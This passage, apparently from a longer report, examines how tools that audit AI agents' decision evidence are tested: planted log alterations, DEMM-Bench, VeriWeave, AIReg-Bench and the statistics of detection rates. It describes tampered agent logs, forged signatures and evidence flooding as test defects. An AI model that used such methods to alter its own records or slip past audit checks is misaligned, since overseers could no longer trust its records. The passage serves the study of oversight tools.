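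They also controlled how conspicuous the changes were. Before using the altered logs, they showed a strong language model each original beside its altered copy and asked which was altered. They accepted the set only when the model did no better than chance over all the pairs, which took five rounds of repairs to the program that made the changes. Without such a check, a tool might find planted defects by spotting clumsy edits.

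The readers saw each original and its altered copy in separate sessions. This gives two figures for each reader, shown here for 115 matched pairs.

| Reader | Altered logs it called altered | Clean logs it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three human annotators | 37% | 10% |

Gemini correctly flagged far more of the altered logs than Claude did, but it also called two in five clean logs altered. The gap between the share of altered logs flagged and the share of clean logs flagged was almost the same for both models, at 43 points for Gemini and 44 for Claude. Gemini therefore seems more inclined to call any log altered, and not clearly better at telling the logs apart. The readers did better than the side-by-side check might suggest, perhaps because they could also compare the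 log with the output of a failing test and the final code changes.

Dai and colleagues showed that such defects could be detected by automatically comparing the log with a second one kept outside the agent's software. On a separate set of runs, with the rules fixed before the logs existed, this comparison flagged 64 of 66 alterations and none of 84 clean logs. The low scores of the language models and the human annotators therefore probably reflect the limits of what anyone can learn from a single log. A designer who planted these defects without supplying the second log would be testing for something close to guesswork.

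A designer also has to confirm that each planted defect is present. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) compared versions of an agent platform with and without a tamper check, under the same planted tampering. The check caught the tampering in 89 of 89 pairs and raised no false alarms in 1,000 clean trials per platform, while the version without it caught none. The paper reports excluding 11 further pairs in which the tampering did not take effect or the outcome was unknown. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agent runs, reports that one test set was invalid and that the developers discovered this only when they compared each planted item with its declared truth.

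How many defects a test needs depends partly on how many checks the tool makes. Hill wrote a verifier for evidence packages and used 16 tampered packages to show that it could refuse bad evidence. He then disabled its 112 refusal checks one at a time. In 102 cases the verifier still refused every tampered package, so the test would not have detected the missing check.

A package can reveal that a check is disabled only if that check is the verifier's sole reason for refusing it. If there is a second reason, the verifier still refuses the package. Hill's 16 packages could therefore have covered at most 16 checks, and six of them covered none. This is a good argument for planting only one defect in each case, at least when the aim is to find out which checks work.

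Hill also found that known defects are a poor guide to the rest. After he fixed four flaws and added a tampered package for each, his full set of tests covered 39 of 119 checks, compared with 37 of 112 before. He then wrote 75 tests, one for each check his tests had not covered before the four fixes, which raised coverage to 112 of 119. He measured this himself on a single program of his own. The approach also needs a tool with a list of checks to disable, which a language model doesn't have.

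### DEMM-Bench

Solozobov's DEMM-Bench is the most direct attempt so far to measure how often tools accept insufficient evidence about an AI agent's decision. It has 64 cases, one for each combination of eight record formats and eight conditions. The formats are reasoning records, message and action contracts, intent-to-execution chains, signed delegation tokens, workflow graphs, lifecycle ledgers, firewall logs for tool calls, and replayable capability tokens (digital permissions whose use someone can re-run and check). One condition leaves the evidence complete and the other seven damage it. Every case includes questions about the same eight properties applied earlier to the intact insurance payment.

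Fixed rules derive the labels from the scenario and the condition, so no person judges the finished cases. Each of the 512 property labels (64 cases with eight properties each) is "sufficient", "partial", "missing", "opaque", "conflicting" or "structurally unfillable". A case counts as sufficient only if every property that the question requires is labelled "sufficient". This makes the eight complete cases sufficient and the other 56 insufficient.

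Solozobov tested five simple baselines. Trace-present accepts a case if it contains any trace linked to the decision. Ledger-present accepts it if there is a signed ledger entry, a hash-chain record, a delegation token or something similar. Schema-present accepts any record that is valid in its own format. The container checklist requires four items: a model or system card, an audit trail, a provenance graph (a map of where data and actions came from) and a compliance package. The source-specific validator applies the format's own validity rules, such as checking a delegation token's signature. A sixth program, the candidate scorer, evaluates each property separately and accepts the case only if all the required ones are sufficient.

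The main measure is the overclaim rate, the share of all cases that a scorer wrongly accepts as sufficient. A scorer can get an overclaim rate of zero by answering "insufficient" every time, so Solozobov also reports the underclaim rate, the share of truly sufficient cases that a scorer rejects, and includes two programs that each give the same answer to every case.

| Scorer | Cases accepted, of 64 | Overclaim rate | Underclaim rate |
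|---|---|---|---|
| Always "sufficient" | 64 | 87.5% | 0% |
| Trace-present | 56 | 75% | 0% |
| Schema-present | 56 | 75% | 0% |
| Ledger-present | 40 | 50% | 0% |
| Container checklist | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Source-specific validator | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Candidate scorer | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Always "insufficient" | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The first three baselines overclaim heavily, as Solozobov predicted. But the checklist, the validator and the candidate scorer all accepted exactly the eight complete cases and rejected the other 56, so the case verdicts give no reason to prefer the scorer to a checklist. This is awkward for the benchmark's central argument, since a checklist is an example of the container fallacy. A checklist is no help in the insurance versions above, because the defects are inside records that are still present. Its perfect score here suggests that DEMM-Bench's defects are not subtle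 enough to distinguish a checklist from a property scorer.

It is also unclear how a checklist could reject the cases with conflicting identities, since the designer made names disagree but removed nothing. One possible explanation is that the baselines read flags in each case's manifest that list the types of evidence it contains, and that the generator set these flags based on the condition. If so, part of the checklist's score would come from flags that reveal the correct answer.

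The candidate's zero overclaim rate is also a weak finding, because its default verdict is "insufficient", a setting the paper describes as "no overclaim by construction". Unlike the checklist, the candidate identifies which properties are lacking, and it was correct on 288 of 512 of these judgements (56.25%). The paper scores each judgement as either sufficient or insufficient, so random guessing would average 50%. The candidate scored 75% on the actor's identity, but 48 of the 64 labels for that property are "complete", so always answering "sufficient" would also have scored 75%. It scored 25% on the operation requested and carried out, which is worse than guessing.

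The figures come from the results by condition. The middle three columns show how many cases out of eight each baseline wrongly accepted.

| Condition | Trace-present | Ledger-present | Schema-present | Candidate's property accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Delegation and approvals removed | 8 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Policy removed | 8 | 8 | 8 | 37.5% |
| Model, prompt and tool versions removed | 8 | 0 | 8 | 37.5% |
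| Identities in conflict | 8 | 8 | 8 | 25% |
| Links between records removed | 8 | 8 | 0 | 37.5% |
| Only the final action kept | 8 | 0 | 8 | 87.5% |
| Only documentation kept | 0 | 0 | 8 | 75% |

Every count is either zero or eight, so the format made no difference to any verdict in the table. The candidate's property accuracy was also 56.25% in each of the eight formats. Solozobov reads this as a check that the benchmark covers all the formats, not as evidence that the scorer generalises across them. In effect, the 64 cases are eight tests, each repeated in eight formats. Trace-present has an overclaim rate of 75% because it wrongly accepts six of the eight conditions, so the rate depends on which conditions the designer included. If half the cases had been complete and the other half spread evenly over the seven kinds of damage, the same program would have had an overclaim rate of about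 43%.

The benchmark also covers few kinds of defect. Six of the seven damaging conditions remove something and one plants a contradiction. No package contains alterations made after signing, expired evidence or an authentic breach, though Solozobov lists changes in timing and adversarial content as future work. The benchmark allows for a language model as judge, but the reported results don't include one, so they don't cover the kind of tool that companies are perhaps most likely to use on evidence written in prose.

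DEMM-Bench is a preprint by a single author, who also devised the eight properties, the labelling rules and the candidate scorer. He did not register the analysis in advance, and he describes the five baselines as deliberately weak. He has published the cases, rules and code, and says the central claim should be weakened if later tests with independent scorers or real records find little overclaiming by the simple baselines.

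## Where the right answers come from

A tool's score counts how often its verdict matches the expected one, so the score can be no more reliable than the expected verdicts. In the Veldmar insurance cases, the expected verdict followed from the designer's edit. Other researchers give the finished case to legal experts and use their judgement as the expected verdict. Where nobody knows the right verdict, researchers may only check whether a tool agrees with human reviewers about as often as the reviewers agree with each other.

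### Labels from a fixed rule

A construction oracle derives the expected verdict without anyone reading the finished case. Solozobov labelled DEMM-Bench this way, which takes little work and lets anyone with the rules file reproduce every label. He also reports fixing the rules before computing any results, which would have kept him from adjusting them to suit a particular scorer.

Each rule combines a fact with a judgement, though. Suppose a designer deletes the prompt version from Veldmar's manifest before signing it. The change log proves that the prompt version is gone, but whether the remaining evidence is sufficient depends on the question. Someone who wants to rerun the agent's decision needs the prompt version, while someone who only wants to know whether the agent stayed within its payment limit does not. A rule that always requires all eight properties would label the case insufficient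 for both.

Solozobov acknowledges that some labels depend on how narrowly one reads the question, especially when the evidence is partial, when identities conflict, or when the record format has no place for the information. For the benchmark's "verification strength" property, 24 of the 64 labels are "partial", and the main analysis counts these as insufficient. Solozobov says an analysis with "partial" as a middle category is required, but he has not run it yet.

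Researchers usually check labels by having two people work independently and measuring how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who each call 90% of cases "sufficient" at random will still agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 0 means the two agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The random labellers above would score about 0.

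DEMM-Bench reports a kappa of 1.0 for its 512 labels, overall and for each property. But the two "annotators" were two passes of the same rule file over the same cases. The program is deterministic, so both passes would repeat any mistake in the rules, such as labelling a case with no policy as sufficient, and still agree perfectly. The check can catch a program that behaves unpredictably, but not a bad rule. Solozobov acknowledges this and adds that the benchmark should change if human reviewers later disagree with it systematically. Still, a reader who sees "kappa 1.0" in the paper's conclusion could easily mistake it for agreement between people.

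### When one author writes everything

The risk is greater when the same author writes the schema, the cases, the oracle and the tool. If Veldmar's test designer never considers that the head of claims can revoke a delegation before its end date, the schema will have no question about revocation, no case will contain a revoked delegation, the oracle will have no rule for one, and the tool won't look for one. The tool could score 100% and still miss every revoked delegation at a real insurer. More cases from the same designer would not help, because they would all have the same gap.

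Solozobov wrote both DEMM-Bench and a scorer tested on it, and he concedes that a benchmark built around his properties could favour a scorer based on them. His scorer was only modestly accurate on the property labels, so writing both doesn't guarantee a high score. The obvious remedy is for other people to enter their own scorers.

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) provide a clearer example in *VeriWeave Govern*. Their program, VeriWeave, sits between an AI agent and the tools it uses. It checks the evidence for each action the agent proposes and returns "allow", "deny" or "review", which sends the action to a person. An auditor would check the evidence after the action, but the task is much the same. To test the program, they built GovernBench, a set of 60,000 synthetic cases in 30 batches, each from a different random seed. The labels come from a construction oracle. Some cases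 contain attacks, such as outdated evidence, forged signatures or a flood of irrelevant documents.

VeriWeave agreed with the oracle on 98.9% of cases. A conventional access-control method based on the user's role agreed on 58.6%, and one based on attributes of the user and the request agreed on 49.5%. The authors explain that the oracle contains the same rules about evidence and review that VeriWeave enforces and the conventional methods lack. The gap therefore mostly shows that VeriWeave implements the oracle's policy and the others don't.

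The statistics can't correct for errors in the oracle. The 95% confidence interval for VeriWeave's accuracy runs from 98.8% to 99.0%, but it measures only how much the score varies between batches, and it would be just as narrow if the oracle were wrong. The experiments that switched off one part of VeriWeave at a time have the same limitation. Accuracy fell to 71.3% without the evidence check, which confirms that the check helps VeriWeave match the oracle's answers, but not that those answers are right.

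### Expert judgement in AIReg-Bench

One way to avoid this circularity is to get the right answers from people who did not design the test. Marino and colleagues did this for AIReg-Bench, which tests whether language models can judge compliance with the EU AI Act. They had the language model gpt-4.1-mini write 120 excerpts of technical documentation, 15 for each of eight high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. Each excerpt concerns one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

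In a middle stage of the pipeline, the model writes a "compliance profile", the instructions for whether and how the fictional system should breach the article. Marino and colleagues prompted the model to make the breaches subtle and to put them in the system itself, not in lies or gaps in its documentation. They then prompted it to write an excerpt that showed the breach without stating it. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

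Although the profile looks like a planted defect, Marino and colleagues state that it is not a ground-truth label, and the experts never saw it. One example shows why this was sensible. In the profile for SafeRoute, a fictional traffic-monitoring system, the training data came mainly from affluent districts, so the system underestimated hazards elsewhere. The excerpt describes this bias, but the model also gave SafeRoute a partial correction, warnings to users and a narrower area of intended use. A construction oracle would have labelled the case a breach, but three legal experts rated the probability of compliance at 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, where 3 means moderately likely.

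Six people rated the excerpts, with three rating each one. Two were qualified attorneys, three were law graduates and one was a law student. All of them listed regulation as a specialism, but only two listed AI regulation. Marino and colleagues explain that few people both know the AI Act well and are willing to do extended annotation work. The raters attended a training session and were expected to spend about 20 minutes on each excerpt, or about 120 hours in total.

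To measure agreement, Marino and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the disagreement among the raters with the disagreement one would expect if someone had shuffled all the ratings at random:

```
alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)
```

Alpha works with more than two raters, even when different people rate different items, as they did here. It can also count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. The experts' alpha of 0.651 means they disagreed about 35% as much as shuffled ratings would. Two of the six experts accounted for much of this disagreement, since one tended to score about 0.9 points low and the other 0.6 points high. Without those two, alpha rises to 0.786.

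Marino and colleagues kept all the ratings, which was probably right. Removing the raters who disagree most nearly always raises measured agreement, but it does not make the remaining labels more correct. "Biased" here only means different from the other raters, and the strict rater may have read the Act correctly.

The ground truth for each excerpt is the median of its three expert ratings, which can hide serious disagreement. In the worst case, the experts rated a credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5 under the article on risk management. The median is 5, so the answer key lists compliance as very likely, even though one expert gave the lowest possible score. A model that agreed with that expert would lose the maximum number of points for that excerpt.

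### How ten models of 2025 compared with the experts

Marino and colleagues gave ten language models the same excerpts and nearly the same instructions. The table reports weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered scales that penalizes disagreements by the square of the distance between scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. The other columns show how often each model's score was equal to, above or below the experts' median.

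| Model | Weighted kappa | Equal | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
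| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the experts' median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. The direction of the errors also matters, because a score above the median resembles an overclaim. The model o3 mini was more lenient than the experts on over half the excerpts and stricter on almost none. Asking GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair" cut its average leniency from 0.46 points to 0.13, but its weighted kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722. It became stricter without getting better at telling good excerpts from bad ones. Removing the text of the relevant article lowered kappa further, to 0.654.

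Gemini's 0.863 isn't comparable with the experts' 0.651, so the higher figure isn't evidence that the model is more reliable than they are. The two figures come from different formulas, and the median of three ratings is easier to agree with than a single rating because it is steadier. Marino and colleagues also ran a fairer test on 60 excerpts, in which they left out one human rater at a time and checked whether the model or that person came closer to the other raters. Gemini 2.5 Pro qualified as a substitute for all three raters, GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two of the three, and the other seven models for none.

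These scores are out of date. Marino and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026, but all ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published scores for newer ones on the same excerpts. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) covers a more recent challenge, but it tests assistants on answering questions about the AI Act rather than judging documents. Newer models would probably score higher on AIReg-Bench, but the labels limit how much that could show, because a model that understood the Act better than the median expert would lose marks wherever the two differed.

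Marino and colleagues list several other limitations. Courts have not yet interpreted the Act, and the technical standards that will make its duties concrete are unfinished, so they describe the labels as a snapshot from September 2025. The compliance professionals they interviewed described real assessments as long conversations with engineers and lawyers, whereas the benchmark tests a single judgement of a single text. The human raters could look things up, while the models had only the material in the prompt. The documents are synthetic, and Marino and colleagues ask anyone with real documentation to publish an anonymised version.

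### Two annotators who never disagreed

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also tested VeriWeave on a separate set of 150 cases labeled by people. These cases are invented too, but each one refers to official EU or Austrian legal sources. Fifty cover public administration, 50 cover enterprise IT, and 50 cover data and AI governance. The researchers first wrote provisional labels and froze the tools' predictions. Two outside annotators then labeled every case without seeing the provisional labels, the predictions or each other's answers. This is a much better procedure than two runs of a program, and the annotators chose the same verdict in all 150 cases, for a kappa of 1.0.

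Such agreement is very unlikely unless the cases were easy for the people who judged them. If each annotator had made random errors on 1% of the cases, the chance of 150 matching verdicts would have been about 5%. Both annotators reported an average confidence of 4.87 out of 5. The format probably helped, because there were only three possible verdicts and the annotators received the facts, the state of the evidence and the legal status of each case, along with summaries of the sources. The AIReg-Bench experts had to work out most of this from several paragraphs of prose. The agreement is good evidence that the labels are consistent, but it suggests that the set contains few of the borderline cases on which a tool is most likely to fail.

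Some cases, however, had more than one defensible answer. The provisional labels matched the annotators' verdicts in 120 of the 150 cases (kappa 0.70). In the other 30, the authors had written "review" and both annotators chose "allow". This looks more like a difference over policy than over facts, since a cautious organisation may want a person to check an action that another would allow. Even complete agreement between two annotators may therefore reflect only one of several reasonable views.

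Which tool scores higher depends on which set of labels is used. Against the annotators' verdicts, VeriWeave scored 80%, and all 30 of its errors were "review" where the annotators said "allow". The paper's wording implies that these are the same 30 cases on which the provisional labels differed, in which case VeriWeave would have scored 100% on its own authors' labels. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 97.3% against the annotators' verdicts, but by the published error counts it would have scored only 77% or 79% against the provisional labels. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues deserve credit for publishing a result that puts their own tool second.

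Two widely used policy engines, OPA and Cedar, also scored exactly 80%, with the same kind of error. The engines ran translations of an equivalent policy, so their results don't independently support VeriWeave's caution. The two passes in DEMM-Bench likewise gave the same answers because they used the same rules.

The annotators aren't a final authority either. They had to be familiar with at least one relevant field, such as data protection or IT operations, but not with all of them. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues say the labels are not legal advice, and they call for replication with more legal reviewers and with cases from actual deployments.

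### Consistency where there is no right answer

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* applies its consistency measure to a pilot in which GPT-4o replaces one of two human reviewers of bids for government contracts. These bids have no correct score. The developers chose not to train GPT-4o on past scores, because it could then have agreed with people by imitating earlier decisions. The claim in the safety case is only that a human working with the AI is no worse than two humans working together.

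The researchers had pairs of two humans and pairs of one human and the AI score 200 synthetic bids. The average inconsistency was 3.0% for the human pairs and 2.8% for the pairs that included the AI. The paper treats this difference of 0.2 points as a sign that the AI is no worse than a second human reviewer and perhaps slightly better, but it does not define inconsistency precisely. If the figure is the share of bids on which a pair disagreed, then 200 bids leave a margin of error of roughly two points on each percentage, about ten times the difference. The result is consistent with the AI being either slightly better or slightly worse than a second human reviewer.

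The acceptance threshold is loose as well. The paper first allows the new arrangement to be up to 5 percentage points worse than the old one, so the AI could have raised inconsistency from 3% to 8% and still passed. In the results, the paper instead compares the 2.8% itself with the 5% limit, which is stricter but isn't the test it defined.

Even a precise result would not reveal a shared bias, such as higher scores for well-written bids regardless of price. A comparison with humans is also only as good as the human process, which, according to the paper, may never have been validated.

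Checking for unjustified changes in a tool's answers can still reveal errors. The paper recommends testing whether a system's output stays the same when someone rephrases the prompt or changes the format. If a tool calls Veldmar's six records sufficient, then insufficient after someone reorders them, at least one verdict is wrong, and testers can detect the error without knowing the right answer.

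Researchers could also write two synthetic bids that are identical except that one lacks a mandatory certificate, although the study did not do this. Neither bid has a correct score, but the complete one should not score lower. If a reviewer ranks it below the other, a construction oracle can detect the mistake.

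## What a score on synthetic cases proves

Even when every expected verdict is right, a score measures only how a tool did on the test cases. That is enough to support some useful claims. Others, such as "this tool catches 95% of defects" or "most of its alarms are justified", also depend on how many cases there were, how much they differed, and how common defects are among the packages the tool will check.

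### Claims that synthetic cases can support

Synthetic cases can show that a tool follows its specification, gives the same verdict when run twice on the same case, reacts to each stated kind of defect, still works after an update, and does better than a simple baseline on the same cases.

A specification fixes the correct verdict in advance, so a fictional package can test whether a tool meets it. If a vendor states that its tool rejects any payment without proof of the agent's authority, the Veldmar package with the limit removed is a proper test of that statement.

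It is easy to check whether a tool repeats its verdicts, but a good result means little by itself. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, point out that a method which always reports "medium confidence" is perfectly repeatable and measures nothing. Language models choose their words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. Setting it to zero makes a tool built on such a model largely repeat itself, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the aim is to study the tool at that setting. Suppose a tool rejects one defective package in 60% of runs and another in 40%. At temperature zero, it would probably always reject the first and always accept the second, so its verdicts would be more stable but no more accurate.

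Miller suggests running each case several times at the normal setting and averaging the results. In his worked example, where cases range evenly from impossible to trivial, four runs per case halve the variance of the score. Adding more runs can remove at most two thirds of the original variance, because the rest comes from which cases are in the test.

A tool reacts to a defect if it accepts the intact package and rejects the defective copy. One such pair can show that the tool is able to detect an expired delegation, but measuring how often it does so takes many pairs.

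Synthetic cases suit regression testing because the files never change. When the supplier of the underlying language model releases a new version, a company can rerun the same cases and look for verdicts that used to be right and are now wrong. Such a verdict reveals a problem even if the case is unrealistic, though the company should repeat the run to rule out chance.

A comparison with a baseline is most informative when both programs judge the same cases. Suppose a tool is right on 180 of 200 cases and a checklist on 168. If each judged a different set of 200, the 95% interval for the six-point difference runs from about -1 to 13 points, so the checklist might be just as good. But suppose they judged the same cases, and the tool alone was right on 15, the checklist alone was right on 3, and both were right or both wrong on the other 182. The interval then runs from about 2 to 10 points,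 and the tool is probably better. Miller recommends this paired analysis because it requires nothing extra. It can also show that a tool adds nothing, as in DEMM-Bench, where a checklist gave the same case verdicts as the benchmark author's own scorer.

### Why a failure proves more than a pass

A single package can refute the claim that a tool is generally reliable but can't establish it, because the claim covers many packages. Suppose a vendor claims that its tool notices missing authority in any payment record. If the tool accepts the Veldmar package with the limit removed, the claim is false, however many other packages the tool judges correctly. If the tool rejects that package, the vendor has shown only that the tool works on a short insurance record with one line missing, and perhaps on similar ones.

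A failed case refutes a claim about a tool only if the case is fair. The correct verdict has to be beyond reasonable dispute, the records have to contain what the tool needs, and the failure must not come from an adapter. A statistical claim is harder to refute than a general one. A tool that detects 95% of defects has a 64% chance of missing at least one in a test of 20, so one miss is little evidence against a claimed rate of 95%. A miss on a simple case still matters, because a program that always gives the same verdict on the same input will probably miss that defect whenever it appears in a similar form.

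Graydon and Holloway, two researchers at NASA, used counterexamples to examine twelve techniques for calculating how much confidence an assurance case justifies. Typically, an analyst rates each piece of evidence and a formula combines the ratings, step by step, into a figure for the top goal. Most of the proposals included a worked example in which the result looked plausible, and only two offered more than that (an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts). Graydon and Holloway argue that a plausible example can't show that a technique gives the right answer in other cases, while one counterexample casts doubt on it.

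They reproduced the published examples where they could and then altered them, much as a test designer plants a defect in an intact package. They kept the original weights and rules as far as possible, so that nobody could say they had misapplied the technique. This produced counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. That doesn't mean the other three passed a test. Two were left out partly because their papers contained no example that anyone could reproduce, and the third's example was a poor basis for a counterexample.

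One technique rates evidence by how far it is sufficient, insufficient or uncertain, and averages the ratings over all the hazards that a system's developers have identified. Graydon and Holloway extended its example from two hazards to 21. The evidence on 20 of these scored 0.800 for sufficiency and the evidence on the last scored 0.815, for an average of 0.801. Then they supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into the software that checked the proof for hazard 20, and cut its rating to 0.050:

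```
(19 x 0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765
```

One technique still treats the argument as acceptable, although the evidence no longer shows that hazard 20 is under control. In another, cutting the analyst's confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 85% to 0.1% lowered the calculated confidence that the system was safe only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

One of the counterexamples seems to contain an error. Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and report that the sufficiency rating fell from 0.765 to 0.079, so that the technique now rejected the argument. But the merged version has only three hazards, and 0.079 is the sum of their three ratings divided by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555 for sufficiency, 0.370 for insufficiency and 0.075 for uncertainty. The result still depends on how the analyst divides up the hazards,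 which is a weakness. But Graydon and Holloway's acceptance test compares uncertainty with sufficiency, and by that test the technique would accept both versions. Their other counterexample to this technique is unaffected. The slip shows that researchers need to check reported failures as carefully as reported passes.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) later used the same counterexamples to test its own method. The method handles the incomplete list of hazards well. It multiplies confidence in the individual hazards (90% here) by confidence that the list is complete, so 85% confidence in completeness gives 76.5% overall, and 0.1% would give 0.09%. On the example with one unproven hazard among many, Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their formula is not very sensitive either. They argue that reviewers check an argument's logic before anyone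 calculates a number, and would reject this argument. That is reasonable, but the method then passes this example only if reviewers notice the weak claim, which a worked example can't test.

Bloomfield and Rushby also call the objection about dividing up hazards contrived, because real arguments divide naturally and smaller pieces of evidence would each justify less confidence. This may be true, but it is a claim about how analysts behave that only a study of analysts could settle. They knew the counterexamples, so passing them shows that their method avoids some known faults, but is much weaker evidence that it avoids unknown ones.

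### How much a perfect score shows

A tool can get a perfect score on a small test and still miss a large share of defects. If a tool detects each defect with probability p, and the cases are independent, the probability that it detects all n defects in a test is p^n. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which a perfect score would still happen 5% of the time:

```
p^n = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)
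```

| Defects detected | Lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 0.69 |
| 16 of 16 | 0.83 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 of 299 | 0.99 |

A tool that finds 69% of defects would catch all eight in a set of eight about once in 20 attempts. The 16 tampering attacks that Assay caught in its developer's own tests support a detection rate of at least 83%, if the attacks were independent. A tool that misses one defect needs many more cases to support the same rate. With one miss, it takes 93 cases to show a rate of 95% and 473 to show 99%.

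The error bar that most people would calculate is useless for a perfect score. The formula is 1.96 times the square root of s(1 - s)/n, where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of cases. It gives zero when s is 1, so eight out of eight would come out as "100%, plus or minus 0". *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula is also unreliable for less extreme scores. In simulated tests with a known true accuracy and 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained that accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

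The bound above is the one-sided form of the "exact" interval. Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals too wide and prefer the Wilson interval (a standard approximation) or a Bayesian calculation. For eight out of eight, a Bayesian calculation that starts with every detection rate equally likely gives a one-sided lower bound of 0.72 instead of 0.69, which is still far below 1.

The bound applies only to the kinds of defect in the test. Finding 59 missing approvals out of 59 is no evidence that a tool can spot an expired delegation. A designer who wants to show a 95% detection rate for each of the five Veldmar defects would need 59 cases of each, or 295 in total, plus a good number of intact cases.

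### Cases from the same template

The formula also requires independent cases, which means that the result on one case doesn't help to predict the result on another. Cases from a single template aren't independent. If a script writes 299 versions of the Veldmar package with different names and amounts, and deletes the agent's limit from each, a tool that detects the gap in the first version will almost certainly detect it in the rest. The 299 successes are then little more evidence than one success out of one, for which the lower bound is 5%.

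Miller describes how to correct for this when questions come in related groups. The correction depends on how similar the results within a group are. If they are always identical, the whole group counts as one observation. He applied it to a mathematics test of 250 problems, each in ten languages, and the standard error was 1.88 times as large as the usual formula suggests. The 2,500 questions therefore gave about the same precision as 700 independent ones. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was three times as large.

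DEMM-Bench resembles the mathematics test, with record formats in place of languages, but is an extreme case because the scores were the same in every format. Solozobov's own scorer rejected all 56 damaged cases. If these were independent, the lower bound on its detection rate would be 95%. But they are seven kinds of damage in eight formats each, and with seven observations the bound is 65%. The eight intact cases are all versions of one condition, so they count as a single observation. Even the 65% is generous, because Solozobov chose the kinds of damage rather than drawing them at random from a larger population of defects.

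Correcting the error bar doesn't help much when there are so few groups. The trace-present baseline wrongly accepted 75% of the cases. The usual formula gives an interval of 64% to 86%, and the corrected one gives 45% to 105%, whose upper end is impossible. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found in simulations that the correction gives unreliable intervals on small tests. It is better to write more templates, ideally with several authors, than to generate more cases from the same ones. Miller suggests printing the number of groups beside the number of questions, which for synthetic cases would mean reporting "299 cases from 4 templates". Similarly, running a language model ten times on one package gives a better estimate for that package but still tests only one package.

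### When defects are rare

Most test sets contain a far higher proportion of defective packages than a company is likely to see, which inflates precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose a tool detects 90% of defects and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound packages. On a set with DEMM-Bench's mix of 56 defective cases and 8 sound ones, it would on average raise 50.4 correct alarms and 0.4 false ones, a precision of 99.2%. If the same tool checked 10,000 packages of which 1% were defective, it would on average find 90 of the 100 defects but also flag 495 of the 9,900 sound packages. Only 90 of its 585 alarms would be correct, a precision of 15.4%.

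```
precision = d x prevalence / (d x prevalence + f x (1 - prevalence))
d = detection rate, f = false alarm rate
```

The table shows how the meaning of the tool's verdicts depends on the prevalence, even though its detection rate and false alarm rate stay the same.

| Packages with a defect | Alarms that are correct | Cleared packages that have a defect |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% (56 of 64) | 99.2% | 42% |
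| 50% | 94.7% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.2% (1 in 500) | 3.5% | 0.02% |

A precision of 15.4% may be good enough if the tool's job is to decide which packages a person reads, since it reduces the pile from 10,000 to 585 and keeps nine tenths of the defective ones. But if the company blocks payments or accuses staff of tampering because of an alarm, it will be wrong about five times out of six.

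Accuracy is an even worse guide when defects are rare. At 1% prevalence, this tool is right on about 95% of packages, while a program that calls everything "sufficient" is right on 99% and never finds a defect. Test results should therefore give the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, so that users can calculate the precision at their own prevalence. Solozobov says that DEMM-Bench doesn't estimate how common defects are in production. A company could estimate this by having experts audit a random sample of its packages. Planting known defects in a live system measures detection, not prevalence.

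When prevalence is low, precision depends mainly on the false alarm rate, which can only be measured on sound cases. Eight sound cases are too few to measure it well. Even if a tool accepts all eight, and they are independent, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 31% (the 95% upper confidence limit). If the tool detects 90% of defects and prevalence is 1%, fewer than 3% of its alarms would then be correct. For half of them to be correct, its false alarm rate could be no higher than about 0.9%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 330 independent sound cases with no false alarms.

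## How synthetic evidence differs from real evidence

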